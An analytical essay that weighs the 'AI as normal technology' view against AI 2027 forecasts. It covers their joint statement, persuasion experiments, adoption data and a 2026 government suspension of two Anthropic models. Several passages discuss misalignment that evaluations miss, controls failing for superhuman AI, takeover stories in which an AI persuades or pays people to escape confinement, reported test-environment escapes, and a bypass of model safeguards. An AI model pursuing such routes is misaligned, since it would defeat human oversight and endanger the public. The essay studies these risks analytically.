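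*AI is Not Normal Technology* overlaps a good deal with Alexander's reply, but it adds biological weapons as the most concrete catastrophic risk and uses the history of chess as a parallel. Chess is an awkward case for anyone who compares AI with people who use AI. For some years after computers could beat the world champion, a person working with a computer could still beat a computer alone. Now, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge, the person can hardly improve on the computer's moves. They think few other tasks are like this, so the dispute is about which tasks resemble chess.

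### What the two sides agree on

In November 2025, Asterisk published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement by Narayanan and Kapoor with Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*. The researcher Nicholas Carlini had brought them together. The statement uses the term *strong AGI* for systems that can learn, adapt, work alone and coordinate at least as well as the best humans. Both sides agree that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that if companies built and deployed it within the next decade, things would not be normal at all. Narayanan and Kapoor would take that to mean their view had failed or was no longer useful.

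The disagreement is largely about timing. Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for strong AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor think no laboratory can build it just by making models larger, because a system that capable would need long practice in the real world.

The statement also brings the two sides closer on deception. All five say that alignment is unsolved and that, on the current path, AIs will continue to be misaligned, "often in ways that aren't detected by evaluations". They conclude that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and not give it enough power to cause a catastrophe. This is a significant concession by Narayanan and Kapoor, whose essay had relied on systems first performing well in less important work. If evaluations often miss misalignment, good performance is weaker evidence that a system deserves more access, and safety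 depends more on controls that work even when the system is untrustworthy.

The five still disagree about those controls. Narayanan and Kapoor think the controls can manage AI's effects even if alignment remains unsolved. The other three, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, accept this for weaker systems but expect the controls to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman.

Some of the shared forecasts already look too cautious. All five expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, but by September 2026 an OpenAI model had solved a Millennium Prize problem. Mathematics may be a special case, because it needs no experiments. Narayanan and Kapoor have also said in advance that a breakthrough in capability should not count against their view. This is consistent, because their view is mainly about what happens between a breakthrough and its effects. But they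 are also confident that strong AGI is far off, which is a claim about capability, so rapid progress does count against it.

### Persuasion and the self-interest clause

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people are already close to the limits of some skills. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software tools, at forecasting events such as elections. They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest. The prediction about persuasion matters to the takeover argument because in several of the stories an AI talks its way out of confinement or recruits human helpers.

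*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares AI with several kinds of human persuader in 18,978 typed conversations. In the first three of its four experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, talked to a person or an AI that tried to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. The table gives the average change compared with people who had chatted about something non-political.

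| Human persuaders | Change they caused (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, prepared in advance and could win prizes of up to £1,000. During coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have said in their place. No individual persuader in the first two experiments clearly did better than the AI.

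The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote replies of 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as the debaters, it only tied with the coached debaters. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a company that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, while the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

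None of this refutes the prediction as Narayanan and Kapoor worded it. Giving away a few pence is barely against anyone's self-interest, and people often give to charity willingly. Narayanan and Kapoor had already made this objection to an earlier study, in which people could give up a £20 bonus. The humans also worked alone, without software tools, and could not paste in prepared text. A team with a file of ready-made arguments might have closed much of the gap.

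The results do weaken the reasoning behind the prediction. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that people already perform close to the limit in such tasks, and that speed gives machines a decisive advantage in few areas. In these conversations people fell well short of the limit, in large part because they were slower.

The prediction is also less reassuring than it sounds because it covers only persuading people to act against their own interests. An AI seeking power could pay people, as Bostrom's AI does, or lie about what it wanted, and they would not see themselves as acting against their interests. A laboratory worker offered a generous fee to mix some vials, for example, might see only the benefit of taking the job.

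The experiments are still a long way from showing that an AI could gain power by persuading people. The conversations were between strangers, in text, and the participants had agreed to take part. When Hackenburg and colleagues questioned people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, though the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared. This would be a serious limitation for a campaign that had to keep millions of people on its side, but not for an AI that needed one engineer to open one door.

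### Adoption figures

Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study in which 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. Alexander and colleagues cite a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT in clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor reply with an American Medical Association survey, in which about 12 percent of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent in 2023. Survey results can differ this much because "using AI" can mean anything from typing up notes to choosing a treatment.

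Alexander and colleagues also cite a study in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 percent in a year, and a survey in which 51 percent of government employees used it daily or several times a week. Neither figure measures how much of the work AI did. The small share of working hours is more informative. It supports Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast that people will not hand over most work quickly, though the figure is now more than two years old.

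But an average reveals little about the users who matter most to the takeover argument. Alexander and colleagues note that AI was writing 30 percent of Microsoft's code in 2025, according to its chief executive, Satya Nadella. This fits their view that the most aggressive adopters are far ahead of the rest. A system that writes much of a technology company's software has more opportunity to do harm than one that summarises emails for an accountant, although writing code under an engineer's direction is not the same as holding power.

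The escapes from test environments in July 2026 are a further problem for the argument, because Narayanan and Kapoor think AI's risks come far more from deployment than from development. Slow adoption by businesses cannot protect against a system that does damage before release. In that case, protection has to come from the company's own controls and from regulators who can inspect them.

### The withdrawal of two models in June 2026

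On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order, which the Commerce Department issued under export controls, also covered foreign nationals living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by switching both models off for every customer, and it did so that day (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026).

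Fable was a public version of Mythos with safeguards to keep users away from its hacking abilities. According to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, officials acted after learning of a way around the safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method had revealed only a few minor software flaws, which other companies' models could also find. 9to5Mac relayed an Axios report that another company had warned officials about the method, and that the administration had earlier tried and failed to stop the release. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's announcement that the export controls were over. He made it on June 30, after Anthropic had added more safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Customers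 regained access the next day.

Within a few hours, a government made a company withdraw a product that, by Anthropic's account, hundreds of millions of people could use. This is good evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's belief that institutions can control the companies that make AI. It also counts against any story in which officials are too slow or too timid to interrupt a successful product. If Axios is right about the source of the warning, competition helped too, because a rival had a reason to look for faults and report them.

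The case is much weaker evidence about misaligned AI. The officials feared that people would misuse the models, and nobody suggested that the models had hidden aims. Anthropic also obeyed, but a letter to a company would do nothing about an AI that had already copied itself onto other people's computers. The order about foreign nationals also did not prevent Anthropic's American employees from running the models or training better ones.

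It is also unclear how reliable this check would be. President Trump had signed an executive order on advanced AI earlier in June. Just Security noted that the order created no mandatory licensing and that the administration could not lawfully have imposed it without statutory authority. Two weeks after the withdrawal, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that companies still needed the government's approval in practice, pointing out that OpenAI had limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes a "voluntary framework" that the administration reportedly finished in early August but kept from the public.

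Without published rules, outsiders cannot easily tell whether officials are responding to danger or to something else. Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models in February, after a dispute about military contracts, and Kahn reports that some observers saw the June order as further punishment. Anthropic said it wanted the government to be able to block unsafe systems, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law. If the power is left to their discretion, officials could use it against a fairly safe company they dislike and spare a dangerous one they favour.

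Narayanan and Kapoor might not welcome the example anyway, because they urge governments to reject *nonproliferation* policies, which try to limit who can have powerful AI, and they count export controls among them. They argue that if only a few companies have the best models, one leak or one shared flaw can do far more damage, and defenders lose tools they need. The June order did take Fable away from the people who were using it to find and fix faults in their own software.
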